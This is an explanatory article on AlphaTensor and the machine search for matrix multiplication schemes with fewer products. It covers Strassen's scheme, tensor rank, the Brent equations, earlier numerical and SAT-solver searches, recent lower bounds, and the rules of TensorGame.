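# AlphaTensor and the machine search for faster matrix multiplication: provably correct algorithms, and the limits of systems built for one problem

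## What a matrix multiplication algorithm is, and how its correctness is proved

AlphaTensor is DeepMind's artificial intelligence system for finding algorithms that multiply matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers used in neural networks and most scientific computing. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues) introduced it in October 2022. For several sizes of matrix, AlphaTensor found algorithms that use fewer multiplications than any previously known. Anyone with a computer can confirm, in well under a second, that one of these algorithms gives the right answer for every possible pair of matrices of the given size. Such a guarantee is rare for the output of a neural network, and it rests on a small amount of algebra, most of it from 1969 and 1970.

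### Eight products, or seven

To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, take a row of A and a column of B, multiply their entries in pairs and add up the results. Each row and column give one entry of the product C. For 2×2 matrices:

- c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁
- c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
- c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁
- c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂

That makes eight multiplications and four additions. For n×n matrices the same method takes n³ multiplications and n²(n−1) additions, and for a long time nobody had reason to suspect that there was a better one. Then in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2×2 case with seven multiplications. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3x3 Matrices*, writes it out like this:

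| Seven products | Four outputs |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

It is not obvious that this works, but it is easy to check. Take c₁₁ and multiply out its four ingredients:

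- m₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- m₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
- −m₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- m₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

The four lines sum to a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, the correct value, because all the other terms cancel. Similar calculations show that the other three outputs are also correct.

A recipe of this kind is called a *scheme*. Each of its products is a weighted sum of entries of A times a weighted sum of entries of B, and each output entry is a weighted sum of these products. The *multiplication count* of a scheme is the number of these products. It excludes additions and multiplications by the fixed weights.

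Counting only multiplications hides the fact that Strassen's scheme is slower than the standard method for 2×2 matrices of numbers. The scheme uses one fewer multiplication but fourteen more additions (18 instead of 4), and a modern chip takes about as long to add as to multiply, as Bläser (2013) points out in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*. The scheme is useful for larger matrices.

### Blocks within blocks

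The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* gives the example of a 20,000-by-20,000 matrix, which can also be read as a 2×2 matrix whose four entries are 10,000-by-10,000 blocks. Strassen's scheme then multiplies two such matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Each of those seven is itself a matrix multiplication, so the scheme applies again, with 5,000-by-5,000 blocks, and so on.

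Additions matter much less when the entries are blocks. Adding two n×n blocks takes n² operations, while multiplying them in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, so when the blocks are large, avoiding one block multiplication saves much more work than fourteen extra additions require.

The saving compounds when the scheme is applied recursively. If n = 2ᵏ, the ordinary method needs 8ᵏ = n³ multiplications of numbers. Strassen's scheme, repeated through all k levels, needs 7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. For n = 1,024, that is roughly 282 million multiplications against 1,074 million. Strassen's scheme also needs 6(7ᵏ − 4ᵏ) additions, by Bläser's proof. When every operation is counted and the recursion runs down to single numbers, the ordinary method needs fewer operations at n = 512 (268 million against 281 million) but more at n = 1,024 (2.15 billion against 1.97 billion).

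All this works only because the check of c₁₁ never swapped the order of an entry of A and an entry of B in a product. For numbers, xy and yx are equal, but for matrices they usually are not, so a recipe that relies on swapping fails when its entries are blocks. Rudich and Rousseau (2026), in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over ℤ*, mention one such recipe, by Rosowski, which multiplies 3×3 matrices with 21 multiplications. That is fewer than any known scheme needs, but the recipe cannot be used recursively. They also proved that any program with integer constants that correctly multiplies blocks of every size can be turned into a scheme with no more multiplications, so schemes are general enough for recursive use.

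Theorists measure progress on large matrices by the *exponent* ω, the smallest power for which n×n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations as n grows. It cannot be less than 2, since the answer alone has n² entries. The ordinary method shows that ω is at most 3 and Strassen's scheme that it is at most 2.81. Any scheme for small matrices gives an upper limit on ω. If it multiplies an n×m matrix by an m×p matrix, a problem of *format* n×m×p, with R products, then

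ω ≤ 3 · log R / log(nmp).

The 3 in the formula comes from combining three schemes, because nesting a rectangular scheme inside itself does not give a square one. A scheme for format n×m×p can be rearranged into schemes for m×p×n and p×n×m, each with the same R products. Nesting the three gives a scheme for square matrices with nmp rows and columns that uses R³ products. Applying this scheme recursively to blocks gives the formula.

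For Strassen's scheme the formula gives log 7 / log 2, or about 2.807, as expected. For format 2×3×3, where the best scheme has 15 products, it gives 2.811, which is slightly worse. The formula also gives the maximum number of products a scheme of each size can use and still beat Strassen on large matrices. For 3×3 the maximum is 21, compared with the ordinary 27. For 4×4 it is 48, compared with 64, because two levels of Strassen already give 7 × 7 = 49. For 5×5 it is 91, compared with 125. A difference of one product can therefore determine whether a small scheme improves on Strassen for large matrices.

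### The same problem as a block of zeros and ones

Searching for schemes as lists of formulas is awkward. A different description suits computers better. Number the entries of each 2×2 matrix from 1 to 4, row by row, so that a₁₂ becomes a₂ and b₂₁ becomes b₃. Now take a cube of 4×4×4 cells. Put a 1 in cell (i, j, k) if the product aᵢbⱼ belongs in output cₖ, and a 0 if it does not. Eight of the 64 cells get a 1:

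| Output | Correct value | Cells that hold a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | a₁b₁ + a₂b₃ | (1,1,1) and (2,3,1) |
| c₂ | a₁b₂ + a₂b₄ | (1,2,2) and (2,4,2) |
| c₃ | a₃b₁ + a₄b₃ | (3,1,3) and (4,3,3) |
| c₄ | a₃b₂ + a₄b₄ | (3,2,4) and (4,4,4) |

This is the *matrix multiplication tensor* for 2×2 matrices ("tensor" here means an array of numbers with three directions instead of two). It describes the task itself, so it is the same whichever 2×2 matrices one wants to multiply. For format n×m×p, the array measures nm by mp by pn and contains nmp ones.

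Each product in a scheme also fills such an array. Strassen's m₅ is (a₁ + a₂)b₄, which enters c₁ with a minus sign and c₂ with a plus sign. Its weights are u = (1, 1, 0, 0) for the entries of A, v = (0, 0, 0, 1) for the entries of B and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0) for the outputs. Putting the number uᵢvⱼwₖ in each cell (i, j, k) gives an array called a *rank-one term*. Here it has four nonzero cells: +1 at (1,4,2) and (2,4,2), and −1 at (1,4,1) and (2,4,1).

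Of those four, only (2,4,2) is one of the eight cells that should hold a 1. The other three are errors that other products must cancel. A −1 from m₃ cancels the +1 at (1,4,2), and m₁ and m₇ cancel the two −1s in c₁. In total, the seven terms contribute 32 nonzero numbers, twenty of them +1 and twelve −1. Every −1 cancels a +1 in the same cell, and the remaining eight +1s are exactly the eight ones of the tensor.

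So a scheme with R products and a sum of R rank-one terms that equals the tensor are two ways of writing the same thing. Fawzi and colleagues turn the terms into an algorithm in two steps. For each term, the algorithm sums A's entries with the weights in u, sums B's entries with the weights in v, and multiplies the two sums. It then computes each output by adding up these products with the weights in w. The ordinary method is also a sum of this kind, with eight terms that each have a single 1.

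The *tensor rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. For a matrix multiplication tensor, this is the lowest possible multiplication count. The rank of an ordinary matrix is defined similarly, and a computer can find it quickly. But finding the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, as Bläser notes, which means no known method is fast on all cases, and most computer scientists expect none exists. Progress on particular tensors is still possible, but this difficulty explains why people have had to search for good schemes instead of calculating them directly.

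### Which numbers count

Tensor rank depends on which numbers the weights can be. The most important choice in this field is between ordinary numbers and *arithmetic modulo 2*, or Z2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Minus signs are unnecessary in Z2 because −1 equals 1, and a search has only two values to try for each weight.

Replacing each even weight with 0 and each odd weight with 1 turns any scheme with whole-number weights into a scheme modulo 2. The reverse often fails. If a scheme's terms add up to 2 in a cell that should hold 0, that cell is correct modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0, but wrong for ordinary numbers. Turning a scheme modulo 2 into one for ordinary numbers is called *lifting*, and some schemes cannot be lifted. AlphaTensor's best-known result, a 4×4 scheme with 47 products, is valid only modulo 2. For the same size, *A more accurate rational non-commutative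 algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a 48-product scheme with ordinary fractions as weights.

One half has no counterpart modulo 2, because 2 equals 0 there and division by zero is impossible. A scheme with halves among its weights could therefore, in principle, use fewer products than any scheme modulo 2, so a record means little unless one knows which arithmetic it applies to. *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over F2* (2026) relies on the fact that enlarging the set of allowed numbers, say from fractions to all real numbers, never raises the rank.

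### What "provably correct" means

A scheme is correct if and only if it satisfies one equation for each cell of the tensor. The coefficient of aᵢbⱼ in output cₖ is the sum of uᵢvⱼwₖ over all R products, and it must be 1 where the tensor has a 1 and 0 everywhere else. These equations are called the *Brent equations*, after Richard Brent, who wrote them down in 1970. For n×n matrices there are n⁶ of them: 64 for 2×2, 729 for 3×3 and 4,096 for 4×4.

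If all the equations hold, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices, because the equations don't depend on the matrices' entries. If even one fails, say the one for cell (i, j, k), the scheme computes output k incorrectly when A has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and B has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The scheme is therefore correct exactly when all the equations hold, which makes checking them a much stronger test than running a program on a million random matrices and finding no mistakes.

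The test is easy to run. For a 3×3 scheme with 23 products, it means working out 729 sums of 23 small terms, fewer than 17,000 terms in all. Finding the weights is much harder, because the same 729 equations then have 621 unknowns, each equation multiplies unknowns together three at a time, and no general method solves systems of that size. Marijn Heule, Manuel Kauers and Martina Seidl note in *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019) that checking such a scheme is easy, but how to construct one from scratch is not obvious. Modulo 2, the problem becomes one of pure logic. *SAT Certificates for the Matrix-Multiplication Challenges over F2* (2026) states it using 621 unknowns that are each either 0 or 1, with "exclusive or" in place of addition.

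Because an exact check takes little computation and fully establishes whether a scheme is correct, nobody has to trust the method that found it. Stapleton (2025), in *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3x3 Matrix Multiplication*, trained small neural networks on random pairs of matrices until their answers were nearly right, pushed the weights towards −1, 0 and 1, rounded them, and then tested the result exactly. Only that final test guarantees that the scheme is correct. Perminov collected 62,029 different 3×3 schemes with 23 products, more than half of them from a numerical method that starts with approximations and the rest from random walks, and checked every one against the same exact equations.

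A scheme must be checked exactly because an approximate solution may have no exact one near it. Multiplying a 2×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix requires at least 11 products, and 11 are enough. Bläser explains how to get as close as one likes to the right answer with 10, using weights that grow without limit as the error shrinks. Judging a search only by the size of its error could therefore lead to the false conclusion that it had found an exact 10-product scheme.

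One still has to trust the checking program and whoever copied the weights into it. The program is a few dozen lines of code rather than a large neural network, but people do make mistakes there. Sun (2026), in *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3x3 Matrix Multiplication*, checks all 729 equations in whole numbers, then repeats the check modulo 2 and modulo 3. The repetition is mathematically redundant, but Sun keeps it because it helps to catch wrong signs and swapped coordinates in the code. The guarantee also covers only exact arithmetic. Computers round most numbers, and two correct schemes can build up different amounts of rounding error.

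### Correct is not the same as best

Checking the Brent equations can prove that a scheme works, but not that it uses the fewest possible products. To show that 23 products are the minimum for 3×3 matrices, one has to rule out every scheme with 22. Even modulo 2, where the possibilities are finite, the 594 weights can be set in 2⁵⁹⁴ ways, a number with 179 digits.

By 1971 Winograd, and separately Hopcroft and Kerr, had proved that the minimum for 2×2 matrices is seven products. For 3×3 matrices, Julian Laderman published a scheme with 23 products in 1976, and half a century later nobody has found one with 22. Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary. No one improved on this bound until 2026, when the lower bound modulo 2 rose to 20 in March and 21 in September. Rudich and Rousseau then raised it to 22. Their proof is about a million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer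 checks every step of an argument, and AI agents wrote most of it.

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) closed the remaining gap by ruling out 22 products modulo 2. The proof supposes that a 22-product scheme exists and looks only at its 22 left-hand factors, the sums of entries of A. A computer listed every set of factors that meets the constraints such a scheme must satisfy, counting sets that differ only by a symmetry once, which left 75,327,600 candidates. For each candidate, an exhaustive search found no sums of B's entries and output weights that would complete the scheme. Since a whole-number scheme always gives one modulo 2, Laderman's 23 is also the minimum for whole-number weights. A 3×3 scheme would need at most 21 products to beat Strassen on large matrices, so no scheme with whole-number weights can do it. The argument does not apply when the weights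 include fractions with even denominators, and Perminov reports that the minimum in that case is known only to lie between 21 and 23.

Proving Laderman's scheme optimal in just two kinds of arithmetic took fifty years, although verifying that the scheme works takes only a moment. Most records in this field have been verified but not proved optimal. When a search program reduces the number of multiplications from 49 to 47, it is certain that 47 are enough, but 46 may still be possible.

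### Learning by playing

AlphaTensor looks for schemes by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score, without being given the right answers. A *state* is a situation, such as a position on a chessboard. A *move* changes one state into another, and a *reward* is a number the program receives along the way or at the end. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible move, and the *value* of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward.

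AlphaTensor is a direct descendant of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero uses a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a policy and a value. Before each move, it also looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many short continuations, and at each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far and that it has not yet tried often. The moves it visits most are usually better than the network's first guess. After the game, training shifts the network's policy slightly towards the moves the search visited most, and its value towards the actual result. The next game then starts with a slightly better network, which improves the search.

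Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the policy limits how many moves the search considers at each point, and the value function limits how far ahead it has to look. In chess, this meant AlphaZero needed to examine only 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. This selectivity matters even more in AlphaTensor's game, where each move subtracts one rank-one term from a tensor, and a player who reaches the zero tensor has found a correct matrix multiplication algorithm. Chess and Go offer at most a few hundred moves at each turn, but Fawzi and colleagues count more than 10¹² in most of the interesting cases of AlphaTensor's game.

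## 1969 to 2021: searching by hand, by numerical optimisation and by logic solvers

The search for small schemes began with hand calculation, which produced both Strassen's 2×2 scheme and Laderman's 3×3 scheme, according to *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022).

Laderman's three-page paper, *A noncommutative algorithm for multiplying 3x3 matrices using 23 multiplications* (1976), gives a scheme whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so it works in any arithmetic, including modulo 2. One of its products is a₁₃b₃₁, up to sign, while another multiplies b₂₂ by a combination of seven of A's nine entries. Laderman wrote that he had solved the Brent equations by hand and would explain how in a later paper, but Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2021) point out in *New ways to multiply 3 × 3-matrices* that this paper apparently never appeared. In 2017 Alexandre Sedoglavic showed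 how to derive the scheme from Strassen's.

In 2021 Bläser's lower bound of 19 still left five possible answers for 3×3. The proofs of 2026 settle the matter modulo 2 and for whole-number weights, but for fractions and real numbers in general Tomar still puts the minimum between 19 and 23. (Perminov's range of 21 to 23 for that case looks too narrow: the bounds above 19 that Tomar lists all come from arithmetic modulo 2, and they do not cover weights with even denominators.)

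For larger matrices, people mostly combined small schemes. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) describes the two basic ways to do this. The first splits the columns of the right-hand matrix, B, into two groups, uses a separate scheme for each and adds the two multiplication counts. The second nests one scheme inside another, which multiplies the counts. Nesting Strassen's scheme in itself gives 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, which was still the record in 2021. For 5×5 matrices, Makarov reached 100 multiplications in 1987. Sedoglavic reached 99 thirty years later, and 98 followed soon after.

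### Numerical search

Brent, who wrote down the equations, also suggested how a computer might solve them, as Pan (2018) recounts in *Fast Feasible and Unfeasible Matrix Multiplication*. The idea is to treat the weights as unknown real numbers and make the total error as small as possible. The usual procedure is *alternating least squares*. For 3×3 matrices and 23 products, it goes like this:

1. Fill the 621 weights with random numbers.
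2. For each of the 729 equations, take the difference between the sum and the 0 or 1 it should equal. Square these differences and add them up. This is the error.
3. Hold all the u's and v's fixed and find the w's that give the smallest error. Every term in an equation multiplies one weight from u, one from v and one from w, so with two of the three fixed the equations are linear, and standard linear algebra gives the best w's directly. The job even splits into nine separate problems, one per output, each with 81 equations and 23 unknowns.
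4. Do the same for the u's, then for the v's, and keep cycling. The error can never go up. If it gets stuck well above zero, start again from new random numbers.
5. Once the error is almost zero, round the weights to exact values and check the equations.

The trouble usually comes in the last step, when the weights are rounded. If a rank-one term has weights that are all 0 or 1, multiplying its u by 0.4 and its v by 2.5 leaves the term unchanged, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, but rounding 0.4 down to 0 then deletes it. Rescaling is easy to undo, but other transformations are harder to spot. For any invertible matrix P, the product AB equals (AP)(P⁻¹B), so a *change of basis* turns a correct scheme into another correct scheme with quite different weights. There are therefore infinitely many correct schemes with untidy weights alongside those that use only −1, 0 and 1, and a random start normally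 leads to an untidy one. Rounding all its weights at once breaks equations that the decimals satisfied.

It is safer to round gradually, letting the remaining weights adjust. Smirnov (2013), in *The bilinear complexity and practical algorithms for matrix multiplication*, used this approach most successfully. Pan writes that Smirnov modified alternating least squares to push weights towards a limited set of values during the iterations, and that this "luckily" produced an exact scheme for format 3×3×6 with 40 products. The ordinary method needs 54, and any scheme with 41 or fewer beats Strassen on large matrices. Smirnov's scheme gives an exponent of 2.7743, which is remarkably low for such small matrices.

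Gradual rounding cannot help when no exact scheme is nearby. Smirnov's *The Approximate Bilinear Algorithm of Length 46 for Multiplication of 4x4 Matrices* (2014) presents a scheme that uses three fewer products than the best exact scheme of its day, but only approximates the answer. Its weights include 0.01, 0.1 and 10, which is typical of schemes whose error shrinks only as some weights grow and others shrink towards zero. A weight of 0.1 times a weight of 10 can supply a 1 that the tensor needs, so one cannot treat the 0.1 as a small error and round it to zero. Even when rounding works, the exact weights are often fractions or large integers, as Perminov notes, and these are awkward to use in hardware.

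### Early neural networks

In *A network that learns Strassen multiplication*, Elser (2016) replaced alternating least squares with a neural network. The network takes the entries of A and B as input, passes them through a middle layer of seven multipliers, and outputs the entries of C. Its connection weights are the u's, v's and w's of a scheme, so training the network is a search for a seven-product scheme. Elser trained it on random matrices and their correct products, each time making the smallest change to the weights that would approximately correct the latest answer.

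For 2×2 matrices the network needed only a few thousand examples. With six multipliers the error fluctuated indefinitely, as expected, since six products are not enough. For 3×3 matrices Elser gave the network 23 multipliers and ran it a thousand times, with up to 100 million examples per run. In about 64% of the runs the error fell below 10⁻¹⁴. In the others it shrank much more slowly while the largest weight kept growing, which suggests that those runs were approaching approximate schemes like the one with 46 products. With 22 multipliers, Elser saw only this slow shrinking and growing weight. The result is consistent with 22 products being able to approximate the answer but never give it exactly, but a failed search does not prove that no exact scheme exists.

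Tschannen, Khanna and Anandkumar (2017), in *StrassenNets*, handled rounding during training. They kept a precise copy of each weight, rounded it to −1, 0 or 1 (up to a common scale) whenever the network computed an answer, and applied the corrections to the precise copy. With seven multiplications, this recovered an exact 2×2 scheme, whose 84 weights allow about 10⁴⁰ combinations. Their main aim was to reduce the computation in image and language networks, for which approximate products are good enough. They cut the multiplications in one image classifier by 99.63%, which lowered its accuracy by two percentage points.

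Neither network beat a known multiplication count. Elser's matched Laderman's 23 only with decimal weights, and *StrassenNets* demonstrated exact multiplication only for 2×2.

### Turning the equations into logic

Modulo 2, every coefficient is 0 or 1, so no rounding is needed. The Brent equations for 3×3 matrices become a logical formula in 621 true-or-false variables, with "and" replacing multiplication and "exclusive or" replacing addition. Each equation contains 23 triple products, one for each multiplication in the scheme. An odd number of these must be true in 27 of the equations, and an even number in the other 702.

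SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula. Most accept only lists of simple "or" conditions, so the translation needs many auxiliary variables, including 16,767 for the triple products. Courtois, Bard and Hulme (2011), in *A New General-Purpose Method to Multiply 3x3 Matrices Using Only 23 Multiplications*, tried about 500 solvers and variants. After much tuning, they could find a 23-product scheme in a few days on a single processor.

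Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2019), in *Local Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication*, made searching with logic solvers far more productive. They got disappointing results from solvers that rule out possibilities systematically, and can therefore also prove that no solution exists, but local search did better. It starts by assigning values to the variables, then keeps changing individual variables to reduce the number of violated conditions, so it can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists.

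Even local search needed help, so Heule and colleagues restricted it in two ways. First, they decided in advance which products would supply the 27 ones of the tensor. Four products each got a randomly chosen pair of ones, and the other 19 got one each. Second, they imposed patterns of zeros that they had noticed in one of Smirnov's schemes, which cut some searches from minutes to seconds. These restrictions are guesses and can exclude valid schemes. Most random pairings produced no scheme, so finding a new one could still take a few hours of processor time.

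The second method started from a known scheme, fixed a random two thirds of its variables and solved for the rest. This could give a new scheme within a second, but the results depended heavily on the starting scheme. In 1,000 seconds on a 48-core machine, repeated steps from Laderman's scheme found no others. They found 9 from the scheme of Courtois and colleagues, 561 from one of Smirnov's schemes, and 3,359 from a scheme that the first method had produced.

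Together the two methods used about 35 years of processor time and produced roughly 300,000 solutions, many of which were the same scheme in different coordinates. After removing these duplicates, Heule and colleagues had more than 17,000 new 3×3 schemes with 23 products. They had previously known of only four such schemes with all weights −1, 0 or 1.

These schemes were valid only modulo 2, so Heule and colleagues next tried to lift them to schemes with integer coefficients. They assumed that each 1 stood for +1 or −1 and that each 0 stayed 0. A typical solution has about 160 ones. Two signs in each of the 23 products can be chosen freely by rescaling, which leaves a little over a hundred to find. Algebra software found them in about 20 seconds per scheme on average and failed for only a few schemes.

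Heule and colleagues then varied the lifted schemes and found families with up to 17 free parameters, whose values can change continuously without making the scheme incorrect. So exact solutions to the 3×3 equations are plentiful, at least with 23 products. None of the 17,000 schemes used 22 products, and they found none that they could reduce to 22 by merging products.

That deserves fairly little weight, judging by how one of their predictions turned out. In 2019 they published ten restricted versions of the 23-product problem that they expected to have no solution, as a challenge for solvers that can prove such things. *SAT Certificates for the Matrix-Multiplication Challenges over F2* gives solutions to all ten. They left open whether 22 products could be enough, and Tomar's proof later ruled that out modulo 2.

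### Why the methods stalled

Finding tensor rank is NP-hard, which is a theoretical reason to expect the search for faster algorithms to be difficult. Johan Håstad proved this in 1990 by showing how to convert any 3SAT formula, a standard type of logical formula, into a three-dimensional tensor and a number r, such that the tensor's rank is at most r exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding tensor rank would therefore quickly solve 3SAT and every other problem in the class NP. Håstad's proof covered fractions and finite arithmetics such as Z2, and Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most tensor problems are NP-hard*, extended it to real and complex numbers. *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (2016) goes further, showing that the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations has a solution in the same kind of numbers. In general, then, avoiding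 polynomial equations like Brent's does not make tensor rank easier to find.

But these theorems concern tensors in general. Matrix multiplication tensors are very regular, and the theorems do not rule out a fast method just for them. The more immediate obstacle was size:

| Target | Unknown weights | Equations | Digits in the number of possible settings modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 with 7 products | 84 | 64 | 26 |
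| 3×3 with 23 products | 621 | 729 | 187 |
| 4×4 with 48 products | 2,304 | 4,096 | 694 |

Perminov reports that a SAT solver can do the first of these in seconds, while an exhaustive attempt at the second runs for days without an answer. The third target would have been a new record in 2021. Its logical formula has almost twelve times as many triple products as the 3×3 formula, and even for 3×3, Heule and colleagues had to borrow patterns or large parts of known schemes. For 4×4, the natural scheme to borrow from was Strassen's scheme nested in itself, but nobody had yet found a way from there to 48 multiplications.

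Kauers and Moosbauer give the records just before AlphaTensor as 23 multiplications for 3×3, 49 for 4×4 and 98 for 5×5. Fawzi and colleagues list 80 for 4×5×5. The last column applies the formula for ω to each record. None of them improves on Strassen's exponent of 2.807 for large matrices, and the 4×4 record equals it because it is Strassen's scheme used twice.

| Format | Ordinary method | Best count in 2021 | Exponent |
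|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3×3 | 27 | 23 | 2.854 |
| 4×4×4 | 64 | 49 | 2.807 |
| 4×5×5 | 100 | 80 | 2.855 |
| 5×5×5 | 125 | 98 | 2.849 |

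## October 2022: how AlphaTensor searched

AlphaTensor builds a scheme one product at a time, whereas alternating least squares and SAT solvers start from a fixed number of products and adjust the weights of the whole scheme until the equations hold. Fawzi and colleagues turned this step-by-step construction into a single-player game, *TensorGame*, and adapted AlphaZero to play it.

### The rules of TensorGame

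The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers. At the start it holds the matrix multiplication tensor for the chosen format. For 2×2 matrices, this tensor has 64 cells, eight of which contain a 1 and the rest 0. A move is a triple (u, v, w) of lists of integers that give the weights for one product, with u for the entries of A, v for the entries of B and w for the outputs. Each move subtracts the corresponding rank-one term from the board. The aim is to reach a board of zeros in as few moves as possible.

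At any point, the board shows the difference between the correct outputs and what the products chosen so far add up to. A 1 in cell (2,3,1) means that output c₁ is still missing an a₂b₃ term, and a −1 means that it has one too many, which a later move has to cancel.

The weights come from a short fixed list: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for ordinary arithmetic, and 0 and 1 for arithmetic modulo 2. In the modulo 2 case, the game also reduces the board modulo 2 after every move. Using a fixed list removes the rounding step that caused so much trouble in numerical searches, but Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that it may exclude efficient schemes, for instance those that need halves.

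Each move earns a reward of −1, so a player who clears the board in R moves scores −R, and the scheme with the fewest products scores highest. For 2×2 matrices, the ordinary method scores −8 and Strassen's scheme scores −7.

Fawzi and colleagues stop a game after 125 moves, which is also the number the ordinary method needs for 5×5 matrices, the largest format they trained on. If the board is not clear by then, the player receives a penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. The exact number is the tensor rank of the remaining board, which nobody knows how to compute quickly. The bound comes from cutting the board into flat slices, for example one per output, and adding up the ordinary matrix ranks of the slices. A slice of rank 3 is a sum of three rank-one matrices, so three products that feed only that output would clear it if any weights were allowed.

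An unfinished game thus gets roughly the score it would have had if someone had completed it in this slow way, so a player gains nothing by using up the allowed moves. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, note that the penalty also rewards a player for simplifying the board even when the game ends in failure. Without it, all failed games would score −125, and a beginner who had never cleared the board would have nothing to learn from.

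### Why an empty board is a proof

If a player clears the board in R moves, the starting tensor minus the R rank-one terms is zero. The tensor therefore equals the sum of those terms, which is the definition of a correct scheme with R products. The final zero in each cell confirms one Brent equation, so all of them hold when the board is clear.

The subtractions use whole numbers, so there is no rounding error. A badly trained network may play long games or never finish one, but it cannot reduce the tensor to zero with an incorrect scheme. A numerical search can accept a near miss as a solution, but here a near miss leaves the game unfinished.

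### Strassen's scheme played as a game

Strassen's first product, m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), goes into c₁₁ and c₂₂. With the entries numbered from 1 to 4, the move is u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1). Its rank-one term has a 1 in each of the eight cells whose coordinates are all either 1 or 4. Subtracting it has the following effect:

- (1,1,1) and (4,4,4) go from 1 to 0.
- (1,1,4), (1,4,1), (1,4,4), (4,1,1), (4,1,4) and (4,4,1) go from 0 to −1.

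The other six ones stay where they were. The move has removed two ones and created six errors, so the board now has twelve nonzero cells instead of eight. It looks like a blunder, yet it is the start of a perfect game. Here is the rest of it, with the other six products played in order:

| Board after | Nonzero cells | Upper bound from slices | Fewest moves still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 7 |
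| m₁ | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| m₂ | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| m₃ | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| m₄ | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| m₅ | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| m₆ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| m₇ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the proof that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes at least seven products. After m₁, the six remaining products reduce the tensor to zero. Five could not, because the whole scheme would then use only six.

After five of the seven moves, the board has as many nonzero cells as at the start. Reordering the products does not avoid the problem, because starting with any of the other six raises the number of nonzero cells from eight to ten.

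A greedy player, who always picks the move that leaves the fewest nonzero cells, would never play any of these. A greedy opening, such as adding a₁b₁ to c₁ alone, clears one cell and creates no errors, and no opening move does better. No two of the eight ones share more than one coordinate, so a term that covers several of them also covers at least as many zeros, which become errors. The same holds at every later stage of the greedy game, so the player clears one cell per move and finishes in eight moves, which is the ordinary method.

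A subtler greedy method also fails. For an ordinary matrix, repeatedly subtracting the closest rank-one matrix (the one with the smallest sum of squared differences) lowers the rank by one each time. Stegeman and Comon (2009), in *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank*, proved that this can fail for three-dimensional arrays. A typical 2×2×2 array of real numbers has rank 2 or 3, and subtracting the closest rank-one term leaves an array of rank 3 in either case, so an array of rank 2 ends up with a higher rank. Matrix multiplication tensors are far from typical arrays, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but the table shows a similar effect.

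Looking further ahead helps only if the search can distinguish good positions from bad ones. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (Deza, Liu and Khalil, 2023) describes an experiment in which other researchers gave classical planning programs a game much like this one, with matrices up to 3×3. The planners failed to find even Strassen's scheme.

A player needs to know the tensor rank of the board, which is the last column of the table. The rank improves after the first move, even though both of the easily computed columns get worse. AlphaTensor estimates the rank with a neural network that learns from finished games.

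### Too many moves to list

For 4×4 matrices, each of the three lists in a move has 16 weights, and each weight has five possible values. That gives 5⁴⁸ moves, or about 3.6 × 10³³. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need around 10¹⁷ years for a single turn. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's announcement of the system, puts the number of possible moves about 30 orders of magnitude above the number in Go.

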